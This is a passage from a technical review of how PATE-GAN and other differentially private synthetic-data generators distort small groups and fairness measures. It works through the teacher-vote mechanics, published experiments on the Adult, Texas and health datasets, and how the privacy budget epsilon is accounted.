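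The synthetic records show the other two problems. In PATE-GAN's output, 12.5% of the women and 14.4% of the men were high earners, so the real gap of 19.4 points had shrunk to 1.9. In PATE-CTGAN's output, the shares were 5.6% and 5.8%. Both files pass the four-fifths rule, with ratios of women's share to men's of 0.87 and 0.97, and someone who did not know the real figures might think the data had been successfully corrected. The overall share of high earners also fell, from about 24% in the real data to between 12.5% and 14.4% with PATE-GAN, depending on the mix of men and women, and to under 6% with PATE-CTGAN.

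Testing on synthetic records would not have revealed the failure. On PATE-GAN's synthetic data, the classifier was correct for 87.4% of women and 85.4% of men. A user without access to the real data would have expected an accuracy gap of 2 points, but would have found a gap of 20 points when using the classifier.

MST shows a milder version of the same effect. The equal opportunity difference is 0.173 for the classifier trained on real records and 0.038 for the one trained on MST's synthetic data. But the gap narrowed because this second classifier found fewer of the high earners in both groups, with the larger drop among men. The published accuracies and prediction rates imply that it found only about 29% of the high-earning men, down from 58%, and 25% of the high-earning women, down from 40%.

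The study includes no run without privacy noise, so it cannot separate the effect of the noise from the general difficulty of training GANs on small tables, which Pereira and colleagues consider the likely cause. It also uses only one type of classifier. Some of the published tables conflict. In one, the DP-CTGAN classifier predicts "yes" for 22.7% of women and 13.0% of men in Adult, but the parity difference in another is −0.001. The COMPAS results for PATE-GAN conflict in a similar way, while the Adult figures for PATE-GAN and PATE-CTGAN agree across all the tables.

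### Reading accuracy and group size

Ganev and colleagues report two kinds of result for PATE-GAN, group sizes and accuracy. Size distortion is easier to interpret because measuring it requires no classifier or cut-off. It can show whether a group has shrunk or disappeared, but not whether its records are realistic.

What an accuracy figure means depends on how the groups are defined. If the groups are the classes being predicted, accuracy within a class is the share of that class that the classifier finds. The always-"no" classifier scores 100% on low earners and 0% on high earners, so its failure is obvious. If the groups are men and women, each contains both high and low earners, and a high score may only mean that most members of the group share the same answer. Such a score should be compared with the share of the most common answer in that group and with the score of a classifier trained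 on real data. In the PATE-GAN experiment, accuracy for women fell only from 92.4% to 89.2%, while the share of high-earning women that the classifier found fell from about 40% to almost zero.

Excess loss shows whether one group lost more performance than another, but it should be read alongside each group's loss. If every group loses 20 points, the excess loss is zero. A group for which the real-data classifier already performed poorly also has less to lose. In the PATE-GAN experiment, the true positive rate fell by about 58 points for men and 40 for women, so men had the excess loss, although the classifier ended up finding almost no high earners of either sex.

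Statistical parity is the least informative of these measures for synthetic data. A difference near zero can mean that the generator erased a real link, or that the classifier gives everyone the same answer. Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that even Learning Fair Representations, a method designed to produce fair data, often brought the parity difference close to zero but substantially reduced accuracy. The parity difference is useful only alongside each group's rate of "yes" predictions and a measure of whether the predictions are correct.

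Sampling error affects these measures too. Each of Pereira and colleagues' test sets for Adult contained about 235 high-earning women. With that many people, a true positive rate of 40% varies by about 3 points from one random test set to the next. With 24 people it would vary by about 10 points, so a 5-point loss in a single test could easily be due to chance.

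## Why a small group can disappear from PATE-GAN's output

A small group can vanish from PATE-GAN's output even when the program adds no noise to the votes. Ganev (2021), in *DP-SGD vs PATE*, trained the generator on images of handwritten digits, with one digit cut to a tenth of its normal number. The generator never produced that digit, with noise or without. An explanation therefore has to include causes other than noise. The most plausible one has five steps:

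| Step | How well established | Needs noise? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Splitting the data leaves each teacher with very few records from a small group. | Certain (arithmetic) | No |
| 2. Teachers with few or no such records tend to vote "fake" on generated ones. | Plausible | No |
| 3. The vote on these records is close, and noise often overturns close votes. | The effect of noise on a close vote is proved | Yes |
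| 4. The student gets no labels for kinds of record that the generator does not make. | Certain (follows from the design) | No |
| 5. The generator moves further towards the large groups. | Measured in the finished data, but the cause is only plausible | No |

### Dividing 492 frauds among 284 teachers

The card-fraud data contains 284,807 transactions, of which 492 are frauds. With one teacher for every 1,000 records, about 284 teachers share them, so each gets 1.7 frauds on average. A random split is uneven, and the chance that a given teacher gets none is (1 − 1/284)^492, or about 18%. The expected numbers are:

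| Frauds in the slice | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 50 | 87 | 76 | 71 |

In the 2019 training loop, each teacher update uses 64 real records from that teacher's slice of the data, so a teacher with a single fraud record trains on it in only about one update in 16.

Collecting more data would not help, because the N/1,000 rule gives every slice about 1,000 records. A bank with ten times as many transactions and the same fraud rate would have 2,840 teachers, still with 1.7 frauds each. Using fewer teachers would help, but it would make the votes less reliable. With 28 teachers, each would have about 18 frauds, but at λ = 0.1 the noise would overturn even a unanimous vote 7% of the time.

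The evidence on whether such thin slices harm a group is mixed. Ganev varied the number of teachers at ε = 5. In one setting, the digit 8 had 5,000 images and the other nine digits had 500 each. With 100 teachers instead of one, each teacher had about 5 images of each small digit instead of 500, and the typical error in the digits' counts rose from 556 to 989. In the opposite setting, with 500 images of the 8 and 5,000 of every other digit, the error fell from 929 to 364, although the generator still made no 8s with 100 teachers.

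The digit 8 also disappeared with ten teachers, each of which had about 50 images of it. A group can therefore disappear even when its shortage is less severe than in the card-fraud data. These runs do not isolate the effect of slice size, because changing the number of teachers also changes how often noise overturns a vote.

### How teachers vote on a rare kind of record

If an idealised teacher can tell frauds from ordinary transactions but cannot make any finer distinction, the score that minimises its loss on frauds is s/(s + g), where s is the share of frauds in its slice of the data and g is their share in the generator's output. It therefore votes "real" on frauds when s is larger than g.

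Now suppose the generator is perfect and makes frauds at the true rate of 0.173%. Teachers with no frauds have s = 0 and teachers with one have s = 0.1%, so both groups vote "fake". Teachers with two or more have s of at least 0.2% and vote "real". About 147 teachers therefore vote "real", but about 137 still vote "fake".

The majority vote depends on the slice with the median number of frauds. In the card-fraud data, that slice has two frauds, so its fraud rate is close to the true rate, and idealised teachers would keep frauds at about the right share. If the generator made too few, say 0.05% of its records, the 82% of teachers with at least one fraud would all vote "real" on them, which would encourage it to make more.

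This correction fails for rarer groups. A group with less than about 0.07% of the records is missing from more than half of the slices, so most teachers vote "fake" on its records even when the generator makes very few of them. With 1,000 teachers, the same would happen to the frauds, because 61% of the slices would contain none.

Real teachers are less predictable because they have to learn what a fraud looks like from one or two examples. A teacher without frauds in its data will probably vote "fake" on a fraud that looks more like the generator's mistakes than like ordinary transactions, but it may vote "real" if the fraud looks like an ordinary transaction. Ganev suggests that the missing digit disappeared because the teachers failed to pass on examples of it labelled "real", but reports only the generator's output and the classifiers' results, not the teachers' votes, which would test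 this.

Simple teachers may cause further losses. Youssef and Woźniak used logistic regression for their teachers, as in the original PATE-GAN code, and found that it was also the best downstream classifier on average. They suggest that linear teachers mainly pass on linear patterns. A linear teacher scores a record by a weighted sum of its attributes, so even with larger slices of data and less noise in the votes, it may be unable to recognise a group that differs from everyone else only in an unusual combination of ordinary values.

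### What noise does to a close vote

By the exact formula for two classes, the noise at λ = 0.1 overturns a vote of 147 to 137 about 28% of the time. The noise is symmetric, so it turns "fake" into "real" as easily as the reverse, and it never overturns a majority more than half the time. It therefore does not push the generator away from small groups, but it hides some of the information the votes contain about them.

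The student can recover that information by averaging over many labels, but it gets few labels for small groups. If the generator produces frauds at the true rate, the 320 records that the teachers label in each round include 0.55 frauds on average, and 57% of rounds include none. The other 319 or so records are ordinary transactions, so errors in their labels average out much faster.

### Why a lost group may not come back

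If the generator stops producing fraud records, the student gets no more labels for them, so the generator could start producing them again only by chance. In the original PATE, the student instead trains on public data, which contains the small group in roughly its real proportion. Ganev points out that PATE classifiers performed better on similarly imbalanced data, which fits this difference.

The generator's updates also depend mostly on large groups. Each update averages over 64 generated records, and at the true fraud rate about nine batches in ten contain no fraud. The same network weights produce every record, so an update that improves ordinary transactions can also change the outputs that used to be frauds. As generated frauds become rarer, fewer updates can correct this.

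Measurements of finished synthetic data are consistent with such a drift. Ganev and colleagues trained PATE-GAN on Purchases, a set of 152,369 shoppers divided into 20 buying styles, two of which are much more common than the rest. Large classes gained records at the expense of small ones, even without noise. The team suggests that the teachers saw mostly the two largest classes, became better at distinguishing real records in those classes from generated ones, and so biased the generator towards them. The experiment measured only the finished data, so it cannot confirm that the imbalance grew during training.

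Another result may be a sign that the generator drifted away from the small group during training. When one sex made up only a small share of the Adult or Texas hospital data, PATE-GAN barely generated that sex at any privacy budget except the strictest, ε = 0.01. Training stops when the budget is used up, so the generator probably had the least time to drift at ε = 0.01. It may also have learned almost nothing, in which case the group's larger share would be a chance result of the generator's starting weights.

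A small group can disappear partly because GANs in general are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator makes only a few kinds of record. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), a survey of methods and attacks, notes that privacy noise makes this worse.

Supplying the class shares, as the original PATE-GAN code does, prevents only the classes from disappearing. A synthetic file could have the correct number of fraud cases and still contain no older customers.

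### Tran and colleagues' theory of noisy votes

*A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (Tran, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) studied how vote noise affects different people and groups when PATE trains a classifier. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (Tran and Fioretto, 2023) extended the mathematics to differences between groups. Both papers use PATE with k teachers, m public records from the same population as the private data, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each vote count. The student minimises its average loss on the noisy labels plus a penalty r‖θ‖², where θ is its weights and r sets the penalty's strength.

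The theory compares this student with one trained on the same teachers' votes without noise. For a group a, with the average taken over the noise:

excess risk of a = average loss of the noisy-vote student on a − loss of the clean-vote student on a

Tran and Fioretto measure unfairness as the largest difference in excess risk between any two groups. Excess risk, like excess loss, compares a group's results with privacy to the same group's results without it. If privacy lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% for group A and from 80% to 70% for group B, the result is unfair to A by this measure, even though both groups now have the same accuracy.

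Let Δ be the distance between the two students' weights. For smooth loss functions, a group's excess risk has the bound

excess risk of a ≤ ‖G_a‖ · E[Δ] + ½ · β_a · E[Δ²]

where E is the average over the noise. G_a is the gradient of the group's loss at the clean-vote student, which measures how quickly that loss changes when the weights move. β_a limits how sharply the loss curves. Δ is the same for every group, while G_a and β_a differ, so the same shift in the student's weights can cost one group more than another.

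The next result limits the shift itself. For logistic regression,

E[Δ] ≤ (1/(m·r)) · Σ p_x ‖x‖

The sum runs over the public records x, and p_x is the probability that noise changes the winning class for x. The norm ‖x‖ is the length of the record when its attributes are treated as coordinates. Four factors follow from these formulas, two from the algorithm and two from the data:

- **The penalty.** A larger r keeps the two students closer together, but too large a value reduces accuracy.
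- **The number of teachers.** When all k teachers agree, the noise overturns them with probability 1 − Φ(k/(√2·σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At σ = 50, this is 39% for 20 teachers and 1.7% for 150.
- **Closeness to the decision boundary.** Teachers tend to disagree about records that are hard to classify, so groups with many such records have more of their labels overturned.
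- **The size of the input.** Records with large norms have larger gradients and shift the student more when their labels are wrong.

The theory does not show that small groups lose most, since group size does not appear in the bound for a group's excess risk. Tran and Fioretto also stress that unequal group sizes are not the only cause of unfairness. But size can matter indirectly, through input norms. The experiments rescale every attribute to mean zero and standard deviation one. If a yes-or-no attribute marks membership of a group with share p of the records, its rescaled value for members is √((1 − p)/p). This value is 1 for a group with half the records and almost 10 for a group with 1%, so members of a rare group can have large norms because of the rescaling alone.

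The formulas are upper bounds, so the actual unfairness may be smaller. They also assume convex losses, which neural networks do not have. The proof of the published bound on E[Δ²] contains a mistake: it squares a bound on the average of Δ, which does not bound the average of Δ². Replacing the squared probabilities p_x² with p_x corrects the bound and leaves the qualitative conclusions unchanged.

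### Experiments and the soft-label remedy

Tran and colleagues tested the theory on neural networks with four tabular data sets. They compared white and non-white people in Adult, customers under and over 60 in a bank data set, and women and men in data sets on Parkinson's disease and credit-card default. They used 75% of each data set as private data, 200 of the remaining records to train the student, and the rest for testing. They averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The main setting had 150 teachers and σ = 50, which corresponds to ε of about 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Tran and Fioretto added a set of face images divided into nine age ranges.

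The results agreed with the theory. Raising the penalty or the number of teachers reduced the difference in excess risk between groups, and records with large norms or uncertain classes tended to lose more. But very large ensembles were less accurate, which the 2021 paper attributes to each teacher having less data.

The remedy is to release soft labels. Suppose 76 of 150 teachers vote for class 0 and 74 for class 1. Under the usual rule, the student gets a single class, and at σ = 50 the noise overturns the majority 49% of the time. With soft labels, the student gets both noisy counts divided by 150, which average about 0.51 and 0.49, and its loss function weights the two classes accordingly. In the experiments, soft labels reduced the shift in the student's weights and the difference in excess risk, with equal or better accuracy. Using them also doesn't require knowing who belongs to which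 group.

Tran and colleagues count the worst-case privacy loss for every vote, so in their analysis soft labels lose no more privacy than ordinary ones. PATE-GAN counts a smaller loss when the teachers agree, but this is valid only if it releases nothing but the winning label. With soft labels, PATE-GAN would have to count the worst-case loss for every vote, and so could train for fewer rounds at the same ε. Whether small groups would benefit overall is an open empirical question.

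Tran and Fioretto warn that skipping close votes, as the 2018 version of PATE does, could bias the student's sample and create unfairness of its own. In the card-fraud example, this would tend to discard the 147-to-137 votes on frauds.

### What carries over to a generator

The analysis of overturned votes applies directly to PATE-GAN because it depends only on the vote counts and the noise. PATE-GAN's Laplace noise needs a different formula, but the closest votes are still the most likely to change. A wrong label plausibly also shifts PATE-GAN's student, but this is not proved. It would be a theorem for a single round if the student had a convex loss with a penalty and trained until it reached the minimum, but the student is a neural network that takes only a few steps per round.

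The rest of the theory does not cover PATE-GAN, for four reasons. First, the classifier's student trains on a fixed public sample, from which no group can vanish, while PATE-GAN's student trains on records that change in every round. Second, PATE-GAN's teachers separate real patients from generated ones instead of predicting a diagnosis, so different groups may lie near the boundary. A patient whose diagnosis is obvious may still be hard to tell from a generated patient. Third, no theorem connects the student's errors to a group's share of the generator's output, or to a downstream classifier's accuracy on real people. Fourth, the student in these experiments used 200 noisy labels in total, whereas PATE-GAN uses 320 for each generator update, so at the same privacy budget each PATE-GAN label generally has to be noisier.

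Excess risk also doesn't measure the harm from giving each teacher a thin slice of the data. The noisy-vote and clean-vote students learn from the same teachers, so if every teacher fails on a group, both students fail and the group's excess risk can be zero. Tran and colleagues observed that with very many teachers, accuracy was low while the difference between groups shrank. Their theory therefore supports only the noise step of the five-step account.

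### What a no-noise run can show

A no-noise run keeps the teachers, the slices and the student but removes the noise from the votes. If a group disappears in such a run, noise is not necessary for its disappearance. If it survives there but disappears in the private run, noise contributed, possibly only because thin slices had already made the votes close. To find out which of the other causes matters, researchers need further comparisons:

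| Run | Thin slices | Noisy votes | Student trains only on generated records |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATE-GAN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No-noise run | Yes | No | Yes |
| No-noise run with one teacher | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary GAN | No | No | No |

Each row removes one cause from the row above. Ganev trained PATE-GAN with one teacher at ε = 5, where noise was still present. A single teacher's vote has a margin of one, which noise at λ = 0.1 would overturn 47% of the time. Those runs therefore cannot separate the effect of thin slices from the effect of noise.

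Running PATE-GAN without noise also underestimates how much privacy protection harms the output. Even without noise, PATE-GAN still splits the data and keeps real records from the student, and it does both only to protect privacy. If a group disappears in such a run, privacy protection may still be responsible.

Training length also complicates the comparison. A private run stops when its privacy budget runs out, while a no-noise run can continue indefinitely. If the generator increasingly favours large groups as it trains, a longer no-noise run could lose a small group that a short private run keeps, which would make the noise look beneficial. A difference between the runs can be attributed to noise only if both train for the same number of rounds.

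## What experiments found when PATE-GAN copied unbalanced data

In 2022, Ganev and colleagues tested PATE-GAN on tables with small groups, using privacy budgets from ε = 0.01 to ε = 100 and a run without noise. PATE-GAN mostly shrank the small groups. Classifiers trained on its data usually lost more accuracy on those groups than on large ones, or lost it less predictably. But at strict budgets, these classifiers often did better for both large and small groups than private classifiers trained directly on the real data.

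### Three generators and three tables

The team compared PATE-GAN with PrivBayes and DP-WGAN. PrivBayes links each column to a few others, counts how often their values occur together, adds noise to the counts and uses the noisy counts to generate records. DP-WGAN, one of the top five entries in a 2018 NIST competition, is a GAN that trains its discriminator with DP-SGD, which limits how much any one record can change the network in a training step and adds noise to the combined change.

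The three tables were Adult, Purchases and a sample of 49,983 discharges from Texas hospitals in 2013. In the Texas table, the task was to predict which patients stayed a week or longer, which 19.5% did. In Purchases, the smallest of the 20 buying styles had 1.5% as many shoppers as the largest.

For each setting, the researchers trained ten copies of each generator and drew ten synthetic files from each copy, each as large as the real table. They trained a logistic regression on every file and tested it on real records. For comparison, they trained an ordinary logistic regression on the real data, and 100 private ones that add noise during training. An organisation that needs only one prediction model and doesn't want to publish records would naturally use a private classifier instead.

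The generators had to learn the size of every class for themselves, whereas the 2019 tests of PATE-GAN had supplied the class shares.

### What happened to group sizes

PATE-GAN generally made large groups larger, which Ganev and colleagues call a Matthew effect. PrivBayes made group sizes more even, which they call a Robin Hood effect. DP-WGAN had no consistent effect.

| Groups | PrivBayes | PATE-GAN | DP-WGAN |
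|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes (income or length of stay) | More equal | More unequal, except in Texas at ε = 0.01 | Close to the real shares above ε = 0.1 |
| 20 buying styles | More equal | More unequal, even without noise | Shares often wrong |
| Men and women | More equal | More unequal | Close to the real shares above ε = 0.1 |
| Combinations of age, sex and race | More equal | More unequal | Mostly more equal, but wrong in Adult even without noise |

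To vary a group's size without changing its outcome rate, the team first balanced the Adult and Texas tables so that half of each sex had the outcome (a high income in Adult, a long hospital stay in Texas). They then made one sex 50%, 25%, 10%, 5% or 1% of the table.

In the Adult dataset, PATE-GAN produced almost no women when their real share was 5% or 1%. In the Texas dataset, it produced almost no patients of the minority sex when their real share was below 25%. This happened in the no-noise run and at every privacy budget except the strictest, ε = 0.01.

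Too few records per teacher can hardly explain the Texas result. With one teacher per 1,000 records, each teacher would train on about 100 members of a group that makes up 10% of the data, which should be enough to recognise them. Weak teachers or mode collapse are more plausible causes, but the experiment did not test either.

The researchers also grouped people by age, sex and race combined. They dropped groups with fewer than 25 members, which left 16 to 27 groups, depending on the table and the share of the less common sex. PATE-GAN again underrepresented small groups and overrepresented large ones, and the distortion was greater when the less common sex made up 5% of the table than when it made up 25%.

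### Almost every group lost accuracy

With few exceptions, classifiers trained on synthetic data did worse for every combination of age, sex and race than the classifier trained on real data. Ganev and colleagues sum this up as "everybody gets poorer". Earlier research on private classifiers had instead found the rich getting richer while the poor got poorer.

The losses were unequal, though. Small groups lost more accuracy, varied more in accuracy from one synthetic file to the next, or both. The few groups that gained accuracy were all small and had the most variable results. In a test group of 25 people, one changed prediction moves accuracy by 4 percentage points, so some of these gains may be due to chance.

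Variability between files is itself a harm because an organisation usually publishes only one. Suppose a group's accuracy averages 70% across files, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The group's accuracy would then be below 60% for roughly one file in six, and a user without access to the real data could not tell whether theirs was one of them.

A group's size in the synthetic data did not determine how well classifiers worked for it. PrivBayes produced too many records for small groups, yet those groups still tended to lose more accuracy than large ones. Drawing extra records adds no information about a group. If a generator learned about a group from noisy counts of 50 people, 500 synthetic records will repeat the errors in those counts.

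The private classifiers trained on the altered Adult table show how group size and privacy budget interact:

| Women's share of the table | Budgets at which women lost more accuracy than men |
|---|---|
| 50% | ε ≤ 0.1 |
| 25% | ε ≤ 1 |
| 10% | ε ≤ 1 |
| 5% | ε ≤ 10 |
| 1% | ε ≤ 100 |

Classifiers trained on PrivBayes data followed this pattern most closely. Those trained on DP-WGAN data were unstable, with sharp drops at isolated settings, such as ε = 100 with equal numbers of men and women.

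The non-private classifier trained on real Adult records was more accurate for women than for men at every share. The low share of high earners among women, which accounts for most of this advantage in the original Adult data, cannot explain it here because half of each sex were high earners in both the training and the test data. A classifier that gave everyone the same answer would have scored 50% for both sexes, so these accuracy figures are more informative than those from the unaltered table.

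### Precision and recall for small classes

The team measured the classifier's precision (the share of people it assigns to a class who belong there) and recall (the share of the class it finds) for high earners and long-stay patients. As the privacy budget shrank, precision generally fell faster for the smaller class, regardless of which generator made the data.

Recall was less regular. As the privacy budget shrank, recall for the smaller class fell at first in most cases, then rose at budgets below 0.1. The researchers attributed the rise to the synthetic data becoming more random. A classifier that randomly guesses "yes" for half of all people will find about half of the high earners in Adult, but only about 24% of the people it picks will be high earners. Higher recall at a very strict budget is therefore not evidence that the smaller class is better off.

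On Purchases, PrivBayes was the only generator whose data remained useful for predicting buying styles. Classifiers trained on data from PATE-GAN and DP-WGAN lost much of their recall on small classes even without noise.

### A false link between sex and outcome

PATE-GAN also linked sex and outcome in its copies of Adult and Texas at ε = 0.1 and below, although the altered tables were designed to have no such link. A hospital planner using one of these copies of Texas would conclude that one sex tended to stay longer, when half of the men and half of the women in the altered table had stayed a week or more. The team measured the link with mutual information, which is zero when knowing one attribute tells an analyst nothing about the other. DP-WGAN kept it closest to zero, followed by PrivBayes, which had a few exceptions at small budgets.

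Ganev and colleagues do not explain the cause. The generator may have stopped training too early. An untrained network computes all its columns from the same random numbers, so the columns can be related by accident, and a very small privacy budget may allow too few rounds of training to remove these links.

Mutual information does not show which sex the link favours, and it detects links poorly when one group is very small. Its maximum is 1 bit when the sexes are equal in number but only 0.08 bits when one sex has 1% of the records. A low value may therefore mean only that PATE-GAN generated too few women for the measure to detect a link.

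The team had balanced only sex, so in the real data the outcome was still linked to combinations of age, sex and race. PrivBayes weakened the link as privacy became stricter. With PATE-GAN, the link was weaker at ε = 10 than without noise, but stronger at ε = 0.1. In the Texas data, PATE-GAN strengthened the link at every privacy budget.

### Where PATE-GAN beat a private classifier

At privacy budgets (ε) below 10, classifiers trained on PATE-GAN's copies of the altered Adult and Texas tables were more accurate for both sexes than private classifiers trained on the real data. They were also more accurate for the combinations of age, sex and race at ε = 0.1. The result for the underrepresented sex surprised the researchers because the synthetic data had very few records for that group. They left the reason to future work.

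A plausible reason is that education and occupation predict income in much the same way for both sexes, so a classifier trained almost entirely on synthetic men is still useful for women. If so, the advantage would shrink for groups whose outcomes depend on different attributes.

The comparison also slightly favours PATE-GAN, because the private classifiers met a stricter guarantee (δ = 0 instead of 10⁻⁵), and it assumes that the PATE-GAN code kept to its stated privacy budget.

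Whether PATE-GAN looks fair therefore depends on the baseline. Accuracy usually fell more for the sex with fewer records when classifiers were trained on PATE-GAN's data instead of real data. But those classifiers were more accurate for both sexes than a private classifier with the same strict privacy budget. The second comparison matters more to an organisation that cannot release anything without differential privacy.

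### The opposite failure on the same data

Gupta, Bhatt and Pandey (2021), in *Transitioning from Real to Synthetic Data*, also tested PATE-GAN on Adult, but measured how often a classifier predicted a high income for each sex. They ran PATE-GAN at ε = 2 and compared it with three generators without differential privacy: CTGAN, a Gaussian copula (a statistical model of how columns vary together) and CopulaGAN, which combines the other two. They removed the sex column, trained a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) and tested it on 7,677 men and 3,639 women.

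The table gives the share of each sex that the classifier labelled as high earners. The equalised odds difference is the larger of the gaps between the sexes in true positive rate and false positive rate.

| Training data | Men labelled high earners | Women labelled high earners | Women's rate ÷ men's rate | Equalised odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 27.7% | 9.5% | 0.34 | 0.11 |
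| CTGAN | 9.6% | 4.7% | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian copula | 17.3% | 4.1% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CopulaGAN | 4.0% | 3.3% | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| PATE-GAN | 62.4% | 17.8% | 0.28 | 0.39 |

In reality, 30.6% of the men and 11.3% of the women were high earners. The classifier trained on PATE-GAN's data predicted more than twice as many male high earners as there were, and about one and a half times as many female high earners. The parity difference rose from 0.18 with real data to 0.45 with PATE-GAN's data.

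CopulaGAN scored best on fairness because its classifier labelled hardly anyone a high earner. Gupta and colleagues present its small fairness gaps as an improvement, but the classifier labelled only 305 men high earners when 2,346 were, so it missed at least 87% of the high-earning men.

The ratios in the table are calculated from the paper's counts and differ from its published ratios, which are 0.80 for real data and 0.46 for PATE-GAN. The paper defines the measure as a ratio of positive outcomes, but its published figures match the ratio of "no" predictions. The classifier trained on real records just passes the four-fifths rule by the published figure but clearly fails it by the rate of "yes" predictions.

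Pereira and colleagues' classifier failed in the opposite way on Adult. It predicted "yes" for almost no one and had a parity difference of zero. One study suggests that PATE-GAN greatly widens the gap between the sexes and the other suggests that it removes the gap, but neither classifier was much use for finding high earners. The studies used different privacy budgets, classifiers and data preparation, and PATE-GAN's results can vary between runs, so neither parity figure should be read as typical of the method.

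Gupta and colleagues attribute the gap to PATE-GAN's privacy noise. They also note that its output columns were more strongly correlated than those from CTGAN and CopulaGAN. The study cannot show that noise caused either problem because it did not run PATE-GAN without noise (ε = ∞).

### Health records and student records

Two studies used PATE-GAN at ε = 1 on health data and reached different results. Mihaela van der Schaar, one of PATE-GAN's inventors, co-authored both.

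Callender, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *SynthCraft*, copied records of about 2,900 people from a US national health survey using PATE-GAN with default settings and three generators without differential privacy. The last column below gives the lowest and highest share that those three produced.

| Ethnic group | Real data | PATE-GAN | Other generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 60.5% | 88.1% | 57.8–62.2% |
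| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.4% | 3.1% | 9.1–14.5% |
| Other Hispanic | 10.8% | 3.1% | 9.9–14.0% |
| Mexican American | 7.2% | 2.2% | 6.8–7.3% |
| Other | 11.1% | 3.5% | 9.4–11.0% |

Each of the four smaller groups lost about 70% of its share, which is a strong Matthew effect. However, women fell from 55.1% of the real records to 49.5% of the synthetic ones, so PATE-GAN did not always favour the larger group.

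PATE-GAN also distorted much of the other data in the same file. The median age fell from 58 to 45, and the median body mass index from 28.4 to 19.8. In the real data, women's odds of reporting a past heart attack were 0.58 times men's, after adjustment for the other variables. In PATE-GAN's copy they were 1.12 times men's, with a confidence interval that included 1, or no difference. A model trained on this copy also predicted heart attacks less well than one trained on the real records, overall and within age and ethnic groups. Callender and colleagues published results for one synthetic file per generator, so chance may explain part of the distortion.

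Qian, Callender and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic data for privacy-preserving clinical risk prediction*, found much less distortion. They copied 173,371 records of current and former smokers from UK Biobank, a large British health study. White people made up 96.5% of the real records and 95.5% of PATE-GAN's, so the small non-white group grew slightly. Rare conditions also stayed close to their real frequencies:

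| Condition | Real data | PATE-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| Past cancer | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Asthma | 11.8% | 12.5% |

By comparison, DPGAN's copy of the same data at the same ε contained just five white people.

The UK Biobank table was about 60 times larger than the US one, which probably helped. Qian and colleagues also trained ten generators and pooled their output, so if one generator lost a group, the others could still supply it. But pooling weakens the privacy guarantee. If each generator used ε = 1 on largely the same people, the pooled file could have a total ε of up to 10 by simple addition. The study did not test whether its lung cancer models worked equally well for each ethnic group, and having each group in the correct proportion does not guarantee that they did.

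GANs without differential privacy can also get group sizes wrong. In *MedEqualizer* (2025), CTGAN's copy of a US hospital database contained too few older white women who had survived, while two other GANs produced roughly enough or too many.

Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, tested PATE-GAN at ε = 1 on three sets of student records. They trained four types of classifier on the synthetic data and combined three gaps between groups into one score, where 1 means no gap:

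| Data set | Students | Groups compared | Real data | PATE-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese school mathematics | 395 | Sex | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Open University | 5,550 | Disability | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| US law schools | 21,792 | Race | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The differences are small and go in both directions. A high score is also easy to achieve without a useful classifier. The score combines the gaps between groups in error rates, true positive rates and the curves that underlie the AUROC. A classifier that gave every student the same answer could have a gap only in error rates, so it would score at least 0.90 unless the groups' pass rates differed by more than 30 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also used absolute values, so readers can't tell from the score which group was worse off.

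### How far the results reach

Ganev and colleagues' results on sex and on combinations of attributes rest on two American datasets. The team made one sex rare by removing records at random, so the remaining women or men were presumably typical of their sex. Real minorities may differ from the majority in more complicated ways. Andrey and colleagues point out that a generator may be able to represent one group's data but be too simple for another's, which would cause unequal losses even without privacy noise. Removing records at random does not test for this.

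The team mostly kept the generators' default settings but changed some for PrivBayes, such as the number of bins for numerical columns. Different numbers of teachers, values of λ or training lengths might have preserved more of the small groups. However, tuning on the real data uses up part of the privacy budget, so the best result from a tuned generator would overstate what is achievable at the same ε.

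The team always used logistic regression as the downstream classifier because it adds no randomness of its own. Logistic regression gives each attribute a single weight for everyone, and the largest group has the most influence on that weight. If years of education matter more for women's incomes than for men's, a logistic regression trained on real data mostly from men will largely miss this. A generator could then lose the pattern with little effect on the measured accuracy, and the experiment would understate how much accuracy drops for women when an analyst uses a more flexible model.

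## What the privacy budget epsilon does to the gap

Raising ε often does little to stop PATE-GAN from shrinking small groups. In the tabular experiments, small groups shrank at nearly every budget and also without noise. One reason is that a larger ε normally means less noise, but in PATE-GAN ε instead sets how long the generator trains.

### Epsilon as a stopping rule

How reliable a vote is also depends on the noise parameter λ, which sets the scale of the noise, and the number of teachers, which limits how large a majority can be. Each noisy label reveals a little about the private data. The program adds up these amounts and stops training when the total reaches ε. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) likewise describes training as a series of queries to the teachers that continues until the budget is reached.

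A larger ε therefore allows more labels of the same quality. A curator who wants less noisy labels has to raise λ, which uses more of the budget per label.

### What one vote costs

The privacy loss of a label is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with one person's record in the data and its probability without it. One record can switch one teacher's vote, which moves a vote from one count to the other, so the loss is at most 2λ. The moments accountant, the part of the program that adds up the losses, keeps a running total α(l) for each whole number l up to a maximum, which is 20 or 100 in the public programs that have an accountant. Each total is an upper limit on the logarithm of the average of e^(l · loss). Rare but revealing labels have the strongest effect on totals with a large l.

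For a vote of n0 "fake" to n1 "real", the accountant first computes q, the probability that noise overturns the majority. It then raises every total by the smaller of two amounts:

α(l) ← α(l) + min{A, B}

A = 2λ² · l(l + 1)

B = log[ (1 − q) · ((1 − q) / (1 − e^(2λ) q))^l + q · e^(2λl) ]

A is the same for every vote. B depends on how far the teachers agree, and it is small when they agree strongly. At the end of each round the program converts the totals into the budget spent so far:

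ε spent = the smallest value, over all l, of (α(l) + log(1/δ)) / l

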